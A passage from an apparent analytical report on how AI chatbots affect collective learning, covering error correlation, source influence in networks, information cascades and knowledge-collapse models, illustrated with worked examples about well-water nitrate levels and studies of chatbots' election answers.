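Many studies have also examined whether AI makes ideas more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists to score how similar the responses were. Responses from different models had average similarities of 71% to 82%.

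Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study compared these scores with those for responses to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor and a marketing slogan. Among pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, they found that 20% to 32% exceeded a similarity of 0.8, one of the original study's thresholds. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study measured how similar people's responses would have been.

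Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, made that comparison and found that three models produced less varied stories, slogans and uses for everyday objects than people working without AI. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, had AI and students propose new products. The AI's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to rank in the top tenth, but they were less diverse as a set.

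Both of those studies measured what AI systems produce on their own. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies from several fields and concludes that using AI improves individuals' creative work but reduces the diversity of what they produce collectively. This resembles the effect of the chatbot that made each person more accurate but the crowd's average less accurate.

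But the diversity of ideas is only a proxy for the independence of errors, so a test of independence has to measure the errors themselves. Very different articles can all repeat the same wrong nitrate limit, and sources can also give identical answers because they are all right. A remedy that works for ideas may also fail for facts. Terwiesch and colleagues found that pooling ideas from different companies' models restored much of the lost diversity, whereas pooling 15 models' answers about Colombian law gave a worse result than using the best model alone.

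### Estimating the correlation

To estimate $r$, an assessor needs a set of questions with known answers and the same people or sources answering all of them. Kohli's estimates settled down after about 200 items. For numerical questions, the assessor subtracts the true value from each answer and correlates these errors for every pair of sources. For questions that are simply right or wrong, the correlation between sources $i$ and $j$ is:

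$$r_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij} - w_i w_j}{\sqrt{w_i(1-w_i)\,w_j(1-w_j)}}$$

Here $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the shares of questions that each source gets wrong, and $w_{ij}$ is the share that both get wrong. Suppose two chatbots each miss 40 of 200 questions. If their errors were independent, they would miss about 8 of the same questions. If they miss 24 of the same questions, the correlation is $(0.12 - 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5$. The average correlation over all pairs is the $r$ in the effective size formula.

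For right-or-wrong questions, this estimate can make a crowd look much worse than it is. Suppose half the questions are so easy that everyone gets them right, and on the other half each person is right 60% of the time, independently. The formula gives a correlation of 0.25, because all the errors fall on the hard questions. A crowd of 101 would then have an effective size of about 4, yet its majority would be right about 99% of the time.

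Hard questions rarely make a large group's majority vote wrong, as long as people are still right more often than wrong. Misleading questions, which most people get wrong, are a bigger problem. An assessor can separate the two by calculating how errors correlate among questions of similar difficulty. Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of the correlation.

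Errors in the answer key can also inflate the estimate. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 on which all 37 models were marked wrong. On a few of these, all or nearly all the models chose the same answer, and the test was at fault. Questions on which every source gives the same answer and is marked wrong are therefore worth checking by hand.

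Too much agreement among sources can be a sign that their errors aren't independent, even when the correct answers are unknown. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. If twenty such advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will choose each answer on 61% of yes-or-no questions, even though the majority is almost always right.

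Suppose an assessor asks five chatbots that are each right about 80% of the time. If they err independently and the questions are equally hard, all five will agree on about 33% of them. Differences in difficulty can raise this to 63% at most, provided that each chatbot is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. If the five agree on 80% of questions, their errors are not independent. The calculation requires a reasonably good estimate of the chatbots' accuracy.

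An assessor should estimate the correlation between people's errors both with and without the AI system. One way to do this is to record people's own answers before they consult the system, which may also be useful outside the test. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides, with one in which the person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The second arrangement gave more accurate decisions in every dataset.

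Kohli suggests caution when the effective size of a panel is less than half its actual size. This is reasonable for nine judges but not for a town, because 10,000 people will fail that test at almost any correlation above zero. For a large population, it is better to ask how far the AI system has changed the error of the average. Suppose an assessor measures residents' estimates of nitrate levels across many wells and gets these results:

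| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Typical individual error (milligrams) | 20 | 10 |
| Error correlation | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Effective size of 10,000 people | 99 | 5 |
| Typical error of their average (milligrams) | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The chatbot has halved individual errors but more than doubled the error of the town's average. The larger error doesn't matter in practice if a well's true level is 20 milligrams, far below the limit of 50. But if the level is 44 and errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the average wrongly puts the water above the limit rises from about 0.1% to 9%.

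## Testing whether any single source has too much influence

A population can have plenty of independent evidence and still get a question wrong because one source has too much influence. On the street with the well, Ada's bad strip had twice the influence of Cleo's, which was enough to make three neighbours give up safe water. In a large town, such an imbalance can cancel the benefit of having more people.

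### Calculating influence

In symbols, the rule that gave Ada, Ben and Cleo their influences is:

$$s_j = \sum_i s_i\, T_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j s_j = 1$$

Here $s_j$ is person $j$'s influence and $T_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$. Mathematicians call $s$ the *stationary vector* of the listening matrix $T$. If we average everyone's beliefs using these influences as weights, a round of conversation leaves the average unchanged:

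$$\sum_i s_i\, p_i(1) = \sum_i s_i \sum_j T_{ij}\, p_j(0) = \sum_j s_j\, p_j(0)$$

Once people agree, this average equals the belief they share, so that belief must be the influence-weighted average of their starting beliefs.

For a large network, a computer can start by giving everyone equal influence. Each person then passes their influence to the people they listen to, in proportion to the weights, and the computer repeats this step until the numbers settle. On the street, Ada, Ben and Cleo start with 1/3 each, then have 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and eventually 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Google's PageRank uses a closely related calculation to rank web pages, with links in place of attention.

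### Why the largest influence has to shrink

In Golub and Jackson's theorem, DeGroot learners converge to the truth exactly when the largest influence, $s_{\max}$, shrinks to zero as the network grows. The theorem assumes that each person starts with one independent signal that is right on average but has some minimum amount of error.

The proof is short if every signal has the same error variance, $\sigma^2$. The final belief is a weighted average of independent signals, so its variance is $\sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2$. The influences add up to 1 and none exceeds $s_{\max}$, which gives:

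$$\sigma^2 s_{\max}^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2\sum_i s_i^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2 s_{\max}$$

If $s_{\max}$ shrinks to zero, the right-hand side forces the variance to zero, and the probability of a large error also goes to zero. If $s_{\max}$ does not shrink, the left-hand side keeps the variance above a positive constant, so one person's mistake stays in the consensus however many others join.

The reciprocal of the same sum, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, is the effective crowd size, meaning the number of equally weighted people who would be as accurate as a crowd with unequal influence. For Ada, Ben and Cleo, it was 2.8. If one person has an influence of 0.1, a population of any size can be no more accurate than 100 equally weighted people, and an influence of one half lowers that limit to four.

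### Hubs that originate beliefs and hubs that relay them

Suppose everyone in a town gives a weight $b$ to one hub, such as a newspaper or a chatbot, and the rest to themselves and each other. The hub keeps a weight $c$ on its own belief and gives $1-c$ to the townspeople. Its influence $h$ then comes partly from itself and partly from the town:

$$h = c\,h + b\,(1-h) \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \frac{b}{b+1-c}$$

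The size of the town doesn't appear in the formula, so adding people does nothing to dilute the hub.

| Weight people give the hub ($b$) | $c=0$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=0.9$ | $c=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

A hub with $c=0.9$ mostly originates beliefs, like a columnist who rarely reads letters from readers, while a hub with $c=0$ only relays them, like an app that shows the average of the neighbours' readings. If both get a tenth of everyone's attention, the originating hub has an influence of one half and the relay has only 0.09. That 0.09 comes entirely from the relay's first message, sent before it hears from anyone. A relay that listened first would have no influence of its own. The AI aggregator in Acemoglu and colleagues' model lies between these extremes and has its own formula for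 influence.

But a relay can still do harm by distorting what it passes on. If the app always reports an average 5 milligrams too high, the town's belief rises by about 0.45 milligrams (5 × 0.09) per round for as long as people keep using the app.

These are long-run figures, and many questions don't stay open that long. With $b=0.1$ and $c=0.9$, the hub's starting belief makes up 10% of the townspeople's average belief after one round, 34% after five and 45% after ten.

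### Small groups that everyone hears

The dominant source may also be a small group. Golub and Jackson call a group *prominent* if everyone outside it gives it some weight, directly or through other people. If that weight is at least $a$, the group's combined influence $g$ is at least $a(1-g)$, and so at least $a/(1+a)$. For example, a group that gets 10% of everyone's attention has an influence of at least 1/11. If the group stays small while the population grows, at least one member's influence does not shrink to zero, and learning fails.

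In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal described a similar idea, a "royal family" of a few people whom everyone else watches. In their model, people choose repeatedly and see how well their neighbours' choices turn out. The royal family can still mislead everyone, but a dominant source is easier to correct because new evidence keeps arriving. Rational learners are also harder to mislead. In a model of such learners that Golub and Jackson discuss, a small group blocks learning only if it supplies all the information that an unlimited number of people receive, whereas a small group can block learning among DeGroot learners if everyone pays it some attention.

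A source can also dominate when almost no one listens to it directly. Suppose people stand in a long line, and each gives 90% of their weight to the person ahead and 10% to the person behind. The person at the front has no one ahead, so they give that 90% to themselves. They end up with 89% of the influence, even though only one other person listens to them directly.

Golub and Jackson prove that two conditions together rule out such cases. No small group may receive vastly more attention than it gives, and small groups must direct some minimum share of their attention to society at large. A hub to which 10,000 people each give a weight of 0.1 fails the first condition, because it receives 1,000 units of attention and can give at most one. The line fails the second, because people near the front listen only to their immediate neighbours.

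### Forty people with and without a centre

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested the effect of a hub on 1,040 people in networks of 40. In the decentralised networks, each person was linked to four others. In the centralised ones, one randomly chosen person was linked to all the others, who were linked only to that person. People estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. They then twice saw the average estimate of the people they were linked to and revised their own. Another 320 people revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

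When links run both ways and people weight their neighbours equally, influence is proportional to the number of links. The central person therefore has a long-run influence of one half, compared with 1/40 for each member of a decentralised network. Participants revised their estimates only twice, so these long-run figures don't apply directly. Becker and colleagues measured how much weight people kept on their own estimates, typically 63% in the first revision and 74% in the second. With those weights, the DeGroot rule implies that the central person's first estimate makes up about 44% of the group's final average.

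| | Error of the group's average, before | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralised, centre pulls towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralised, centre pulls away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No contact | 0.69 | 0.68 |

In the centralised networks, the central person pulled the group towards the truth in 30 of 57 tasks and away from it in 27, so these networks did not reliably become more or less accurate overall. It would have been hard to choose a more accurate person for the centre, because people who did well on one question were hardly more likely to do well on the next.

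The decentralised networks improved in 12 of 13 trials. The simple DeGroot model predicts no improvement, since equal influence should leave the group's average unchanged. The researchers suggest that people with accurate first estimates revised them less, which gave them more influence. Lorenz and colleagues found no such improvement in their 2011 experiment. In a dissertation, Becker (2018) attributes this to a lack of statistical power.

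An accurate hub helped much more than equal influence did. This is the best argument for a dominant chatbot, since it may be reliably more accurate than a randomly chosen person. The argument depends on the chatbot's accuracy and on where its answers come from.

### How concentrated AI-mediated information is

The number of people who use a chatbot limits how much direct weight it can have. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. If they all used one chatbot and gave it 30% of their weight, its average weight across the population would be 0.12. If they were split equally among four chatbots, each chatbot's average weight would be 0.03. An assessor should use each chatbot's share of the questions people ask about the topic, which may differ a lot from its share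 of the overall market.

Dividing users among several chatbots does little good if the chatbots all rely on the same page. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built by sending AI agents to collect information on thousands of candidates. In the Washington Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The site's influence depends on chatbots rather than on a large human readership.

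AI systems can also repeat The Ballot Brief's errors. The site credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the claim. The Washington Post found this error, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 recounts it in *华盛顿邮报：一个几乎没人访问的网站，如何成为AI的信息来源？* (2026).

A rough calculation shows how much weight such a site might have. Suppose 40% of voters ask ChatGPT about a candidate and 10% ask Copilot, they give the answers 30% of their weight, and the site determines a third of each answer that cites it. Its average direct weight is then:

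$$b = (0.4 \times 0.22 + 0.1 \times 0.75) \times 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.016$$

If the site never changes its page, and voters keep talking to each other and treat each repeated answer as new evidence, the page's seemingly negligible share of their average belief grows to 15% after ten rounds.

Partisan sites can reach voters in the same way. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes a September 2026 article in Politico magazine by two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The analysts asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that 12 partisan websites posing as local news had covered. The chatbots cited those sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, and the rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. In 7.7% of answers, those sites were the only sources cited in the text. Only one answer noted that the source was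 partisan.

These figures probably overstate how often voters would see such sites, since NewsGuard chose topics that the sites had covered. The ranking of chatbots is also uncertain, because it rests on 24 answers from each. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result, as it offers subscribers ratings of the sources that chatbots cite. The citation rate also doesn't measure how much a source influenced an answer, since a cited page may have supplied the whole answer or a single date.

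The best evidence against a single common hub comes from *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026). Miyazaki and Thompson asked five AI models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for 18 days and collected more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. The models also differed in which news outlet they used most: AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. The overlap in information may be larger than the overlap in websites, because Yahoo carries other outlets' stories.

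Senate races get a lot of coverage, so a model has many pages to draw on. A single source can more easily influence answers about obscure topics. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature about whom chatbots had only basic information. After he published a question-and-answer page on his campaign website, the chatbots' answers reflected it. An assessor should therefore test well-covered and thinly covered questions separately.

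A source's reach also depends on the chatbot and the date. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) found that ChatGPT's answers drew on such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a passage from the Post reporting that Claude at first relied on nonprofit voter guides but was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief by the second round of tests. The results of one round of testing can therefore go out of date within an election campaign.

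### Measuring influence

To estimate $b$, an assessor can record people's own estimates, show them the source's answer and let them revise. Someone who moves from 50 to 53 after seeing an answer of 60 has given it a weight of 0.3. The assessor needs to average over many people because individual results are noisy. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, about one in six first revisions moved away from the neighbours' average or past it.

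To estimate $c$, the assessor can send the source good contrary evidence and measure how far its answer moves. For stubborn sources, a small error in $c$ can change the estimated influence a lot. At $b=0.1$, raising $c$ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the influence from 0.5 to 0.91, so it is better to report a range than a single number.

For a chatbot, the assessor should also trace where the answers come from. Counting citations is a start, but the assessor can learn more by blocking a frequently cited site, asking the same questions, and seeing whether the answers change. The assessor should group sources that copy the same page and add up their influences.

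All these estimates can be checked directly when a source corrects a figure. Suppose a website changes its nitrate figure from 58 to 48, and the town's average belief then falls from 52 to 49, while the average in a similar town that doesn't use the site stays the same. The site's influence is about 3/10, the fall in average belief divided by the size of the correction.

### How much influence is too much

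A large influence can be justified if the source is accurate enough. Let $v_S$ be the error variance of the source and $v_C$ that of everyone else's average. If the two errors are independent and neither is biased, the best influence for the source is:

$$h^{*} = \frac{v_C}{v_C+v_S}$$

The source makes the consensus less accurate than having no source only if its influence exceeds twice the best value, $h^{*}$. For a good outside source, $h^{*}$ is higher when people's errors are more correlated. For example, suppose a laboratory kit has a typical error of 5 milligrams and 10,000 test strips each have a typical error of 20 milligrams. If the strips' errors have a correlation of 0.05, the kit's best influence is 0.44. If they are independent, its best influence is 0.0016, and anything above about 0.003 does harm.

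Harm in this sense may still be too small to matter. The table shows how a source with a typical error of 10 milligrams affects a large town whose other errors average out. The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the true level is 44 milligrams, which is 6 below the limit.

| Source's influence | Effective crowd size, at most | Typical error of the consensus (milligrams) | Chance of wrongly calling the well unsafe |
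|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 | below 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 3 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 11.5% |

It is reasonable to start checking a source's accuracy when its influence reaches 0.1. If its influence is above about 0.3, the assessor should treat the source as a problem unless good evidence shows that it is much more accurate than the people who rely on it. The threshold should be lower for decisions with a narrow margin. For example, if the well's true level were 48, a source with an influence of 0.2 would make the town wrongly reject the water 16% of the time.

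## Testing whether people still gather and use evidence of their own

A town can have many independent sources, none of them dominant, and still get the answer wrong because residents ignore their own test strips or stop buying them. AI can encourage both, since residents have reason to set their own evidence aside when they trust its answers, and less reason to collect any when good answers are easy to get.

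### How a cascade starts

Suppose households move to the street one at a time, and the water is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Each household tests the water with a strip that is right two times in three. The household can see whether earlier arrivals drink the water, but not what their strips showed.

The first household follows its strip, and so does the second. If the second household's strip disagrees with the first household's choice, the evidence is tied, and we can assume that the household trusts its own strip. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two readings. If both households refuse the water, the third knows of two "unsafe" readings. Even if its own strip shows "safe", the evidence is two to one against, so it refuses too.

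The third household would have refused whatever its strip showed, so the fourth learns nothing from its choice. That leaves the fourth in the same position as the third, and the same is true of every household after it. This is an information cascade, and it happens even though every household reasons correctly.

If the first two households disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third starts afresh. A cascade begins as soon as one choice leads by two. If the water is safe, each new pair of strips has a 1/9 chance of both being wrong and a 4/9 chance of both being right. Otherwise the process starts again, so the chance that the street settles on the wrong answer is:

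$$\frac{1/9}{1/9+4/9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

After ten households, there is a 98% chance that a cascade has begun. No matter how many more households arrive, the street is only about as accurate as the majority of five households that pool their strips, which would be wrong 21% of the time. The majority of 101 pooled strips would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, people toss a coin when the evidence is tied. The second household then sometimes copies the first even when its own strip disagrees, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 2/7, or 29%. A slight bias towards one's own evidence therefore makes the street more accurate.

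They also show that a slightly better source can do harm if everyone sees it first. Suppose every household starts by asking the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. Its answer outweighs any single strip, so nobody acts on a strip and the whole street is wrong 30% of the time instead of 20%. The chatbot has to be right more than 80% of the time to improve on the cascade it replaces. (The same reasoning applies to AI agents that see only each other's choices.)

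Cascades are also fragile, because a lead of two is weak evidence. If the town publishes one more strip reading that contradicts the crowd, the next household goes back to using its own strip. An assessor can therefore test for copying by publishing a modest piece of contrary evidence. If many people change their behaviour, they were probably copying. If few do, they may have plenty of evidence of their own, or they may be conforming for another reason, such as fear of disapproval.

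### What prevents a wrong cascade

A strip that is right two times in three shifts the odds by at most 2 to 1, so it can't outweigh a lead of two choices, which gives odds of 4 to 1. A household with a laboratory report could have strong enough evidence to choose against the crowd. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, prove that a population can settle on the wrong choice only if the strength of private evidence is limited. Without a limit, somebody eventually gets evidence strong enough to overturn any mistaken consensus.

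Smith and Sørensen also show that even when everyone is certain to settle on the correct outcome eventually, the average wait is infinite unless some signals reveal the truth outright. The condition comes from models with two possible states. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* argues that this focus on two states has led economists to emphasise the strength of signals and neglect people's preferences.

People must also be able to see recent choices. *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, 2008) studies rational people who each see the choices of only some of their predecessors. A small group still blocks learning if it is the only source for an unlimited number of people. If there is no such group and private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, the population learns the truth. A chatbot that never updates could have the same effect as such a group if many people consulted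 nothing else, even if it was excellent when built.

Learning usually fails when private evidence is weak, but it can succeed in networks where some people see few or none of the earlier choices, because those people's choices still reveal their own evidence. Suppose one household in ten decides without looking at its neighbours, and everyone knows which ones these are. After 1,010 households have chosen, later ones can follow the majority of 101 independent choices, which is almost never wrong. But the households that decide alone are wrong a third of the time.

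### When new evidence keeps arriving

In Golub and Jackson's model, each person gets one signal at the start, so an influential person's early mistake never goes away. Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, change one thing. People still average their neighbours' beliefs, but each also gets a new signal in every round:

$$\mu_{i,t+1} = a_{ii}\,\mathrm{BU}(\mu_{i,t};\,\omega_{i,t+1}) + \sum_{j \neq i} a_{ij}\,\mu_{j,t}$$

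Here $\mu_{i,t}$ is person $i$'s belief in round $t$, and $\omega_{i,t+1}$ is their new signal. $\mathrm{BU}$ is what a Bayesian with that belief would think after seeing the signal, and the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1. Everyone ends up certain of the truth under four conditions:

- A chain of listening leads from each person to every other.
- Everyone gives some weight to their own new evidence.
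- At least one person starts out thinking that the truth is possible.
- The signals, taken together, can distinguish the truth from every alternative.

Influence isn't on the list. Even if the most persuasive person has the worst evidence, the steady flow of new signals will eventually correct the population. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, which can depend on the network.

An influential source must also learn from others, directly or through intermediaries. Suppose a household has a perfect laboratory kit showing that its water is safe, but gives 30% of its weight to a chatbot that always puts the chance of safe water at 50% and never learns from anyone. After every test, even the thousandth, the household's belief that the water is safe will be 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85%.

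Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2017), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, find that simple averaging is one of many rules that work. The weight people give to others' beliefs may even fade over time, provided it fades more slowly than $1/t$. The most important condition is that someone whose sources all agree adopts exactly the belief they share. A listener who counts each source as separate evidence, like the reader of five posts about one test strip, becomes surer than any of the sources. If everyone strengthens shared beliefs like this, the population can become certain of something false, and if everyone weakens them, nobody ever becomes certain. An AI summary that makes people sound surer than they are pushes the population towards false certainty.

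Learning also depends on how the rule combines differing beliefs. If two sources are 90% and 50% sure, averaging the probabilities, as the DeGroot rule does, gives 70%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 75%, and a third method, based on harmonic means, gives 79%. Molavi and colleagues measure such differences as a curvature, which is 1 for the first method, 0 for the second and −1 for the third. Learning is guaranteed from −1 to 1 and can fail outside that range, so the DeGroot rule is at the upper limit.

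### When early agreement stops the experiments

Sometimes people can get evidence about an option only by trying it. Suppose doctors know that an old drug works for 50% of patients but don't yet know that a new one works for 50.1%. Doctors who believe the new drug is worse stop prescribing it and so learn nothing more about it. If every doctor stops, nobody finds out that the new drug is better.

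Zollman (2007) simulated small groups of this kind and found that those with fewer links took longer to agree but were more likely to choose the better option. In a fully connected group, everyone sees an unlucky run of results at once and may abandon the new drug. In a ring, where each doctor hears from only two others, some are likely to keep trying it, and the rest can learn from their results.

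*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wide range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. Fewer links helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, small batches of data and very similar options. On easier problems, fewer links only slowed learning.

The size of the difference between the drugs matters because chance can easily hide a small one. If a doctor gives the new drug to 1,000 patients, it will work for fewer than half of them about 46% of the time. If the drug worked for 55% of patients, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time, so doctors would rarely have misleading results to share.

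Limiting communication is therefore a poor general remedy, and larger trials are usually better. But the mechanism matters when a chatbot gives every doctor the same summary of early results. When the question is close, an assessor should check whether anyone is still trying the option the chatbot recommends against.

### How good advice could erode public knowledge

Gathering evidence takes effort, and people who get good advice may decide it isn't worth the trouble. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens if that effort also benefits everyone else.

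A household that wants safe water needs general knowledge, such as how nitrate gets into wells, and specific knowledge of its own well. It learns some of both by investigating the well. The household investigates for its own benefit, but what it learns about wells in general adds to the public knowledge that later households use. The AI system gives advice only about the household's own well.

Let $X_t$ be the precision of general knowledge (one divided by its error variance), $Y_t$ the precision of a person's specific knowledge, and $e_t$ the effort each person makes. Then:

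$$Y_t = \sigma^{-2} + \lambda_I e_t + \tau_A$$

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t} + \Sigma^2$$

In the first equation, specific knowledge is the sum of what people know anyway, what they learn through their own effort and what they learn from the AI system, whose advice has precision $\tau_A$. In the second, everyone's effort adds to general knowledge. $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, and $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_G$ measure how productive effort is. Old knowledge goes out of date because the world changes between periods, and $\Sigma^2$ measures how much it changes.

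In the simplest version, a person gains 1 if their general and specific estimates are both within one unit of the truth, and nothing otherwise. Effort costs $e^{\alpha}/\alpha$. People stop when a little more effort would cost as much as it gains them:

$$\lambda_I\, G(X_t)\, g(Y_t) = e_t^{\alpha-1}$$

$G(X_t)$ is the chance that the general estimate is right, and $g(Y_t)$ is how much a little more precision would raise the chance of being right about one's own case. Better advice raises $Y_t$ and lowers $g(Y_t)$, so people make less effort. Less general knowledge lowers $G(X_t)$, which reduces effort further.

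Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, $\varepsilon = 1/(\alpha-1)$, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When $X$ is small, $G(X)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{X}$, so effort is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$, while the effort needed to maintain the stock is proportional to $X^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is above 4, effort therefore falls faster than the effort needed as the stock shrinks. With an elasticity of 6, for example, halving a small stock cuts effort to an eighth, when a quarter would be needed to stop the decline.

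In that case, general knowledge eventually vanishes if the AI system's accuracy is above a certain threshold, however much knowledge there was at the start. Below the threshold, it survives only if there was enough at the start, and the amount required rises as the AI's advice becomes more accurate.

General knowledge can also decline a long way without a tipping point. The table gives the long-run results for an elasticity of 1, with $I=10$, $\Sigma^2=0.1$ and the other constants set to 1.

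| Typical error of the AI's advice | Effort, compared with no AI | Chance of being right in general | Chance of being right about own case | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| 1 | 46% | 89% | 85% | 76% |
| 0.71 | 22% | 82% | 92% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 67% | 97% | 65% |
| 0.32 | below 0.1% | 26% | 99.9% | 26% |

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar prove that, in their model, making an AI system's advice more accurate raises long-run welfare up to a point and then lowers it, even though everyone acts sensibly. This holds as long as people know enough about their own case to begin with. Their measure of welfare also takes into account the burden of people's effort. Better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare.

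### The assumption that matters most

The model assumes that general knowledge comes only from the kind of effort that AI advice replaces. Suppose instead that public laboratories and compulsory training keep supplying a quarter of the original flow, however good the advice becomes. With the most accurate AI system in the table, the chance of being right about both then rises from 26% to 84%. That is higher than in any row of the table, so a modest source of knowledge that doesn't depend on users' effort can reverse the welfare result.

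*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) makes a related objection, that collapse requires people to cut their effort sharply, and professional norms, curiosity and institutions may keep them from doing so. This is a good argument against a tipping point, but general knowledge in the table still almost disappears when the advice is very accurate, even though effort has an elasticity of only 1. The best protection against this loss is effort that people would make whatever the AI system told them.

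AI systems can also add general knowledge themselves. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite AI systems that find faster ways to multiply matrices or prove theorems, where a computer can check the results. When they add such a source to their model, general knowledge never falls to zero, though it still declines as advice improves. They are more doubtful about open-ended text, where training on unchecked AI output can make later AI systems worse, a problem known as model collapse.

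Another strong assumption is that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge. This is plausible for a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms without understanding the disease, but less plausible for a household that can ask its AI system which filter to install.

### What has happened to contributions and clicks

Question-and-answer sites are a natural place to look for the effect. A programmer who fixes a rare bug gets most of the benefit without posting an explanation, since the explanation mainly helps strangers. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, which found that activity on the programming site Stack Overflow fell as people turned to generative AI. They also cite a 2025 study of Wikipedia by Lyu and colleagues, which found less reading and writing of articles on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

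These findings fit the model's first step, in which AI replaces effort that used to produce public knowledge, but they don't show that the stock of knowledge is shrinking. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model for general readers, calls the evidence "suggestive". *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) likewise describes researchers as speculating that people will contribute less to shared knowledge.

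News publishers worry that chatbots will answer people's questions without sending them to the original article. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of all respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. Most of the gap exists because only 9% of these respondents use chatbots for news. So the survey doesn't show that someone who switches from search to a chatbot will open fewer sources. Comparing publishers' visitor records from before and after an AI feature launches would give better evidence.

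Chatbot users who click through are less likely than search users to say they want more detail (51% compared with 59%) and more likely to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. Such checking helps social learning, if people do it as often as they say.

News sources can lose traffic without the public losing evidence. If thirty newspapers report the same speech and each loses half its readers to a chatbot's summary, a town may still learn as much as before. But if its one local paper loses a tenth of its income and lays off the only reporter who covers the water board, the town loses all its first-hand reporting on the subject. Similarly, little is lost when a chatbot answers a question that Stack Overflow answered ten years ago, but when a programmer solves a new problem in a private chat, nobody else sees the solution.

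An assessor should count new first-hand contributions separately from visits and posts. For a programming site, the assessor could sample bugs in recently released software and check how many have a public solution from someone who tested it. For local news, the assessor could count the council meetings that a reporter attended.

Such a count should include what people discover with AI's help. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar give the example of scientists who use AI to design new proteins. They also mention customer service agents who work better when AI supplies background information, though that may spread existing knowledge more than it creates new knowledge. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* reports that generative AI can support learning when it is carefully designed and used, but can harm it otherwise. The effect on effort therefore depends partly on the product, and an assessor shouldn't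 assume that every hour with a chatbot replaces an hour of learning.

### Measuring use and supply

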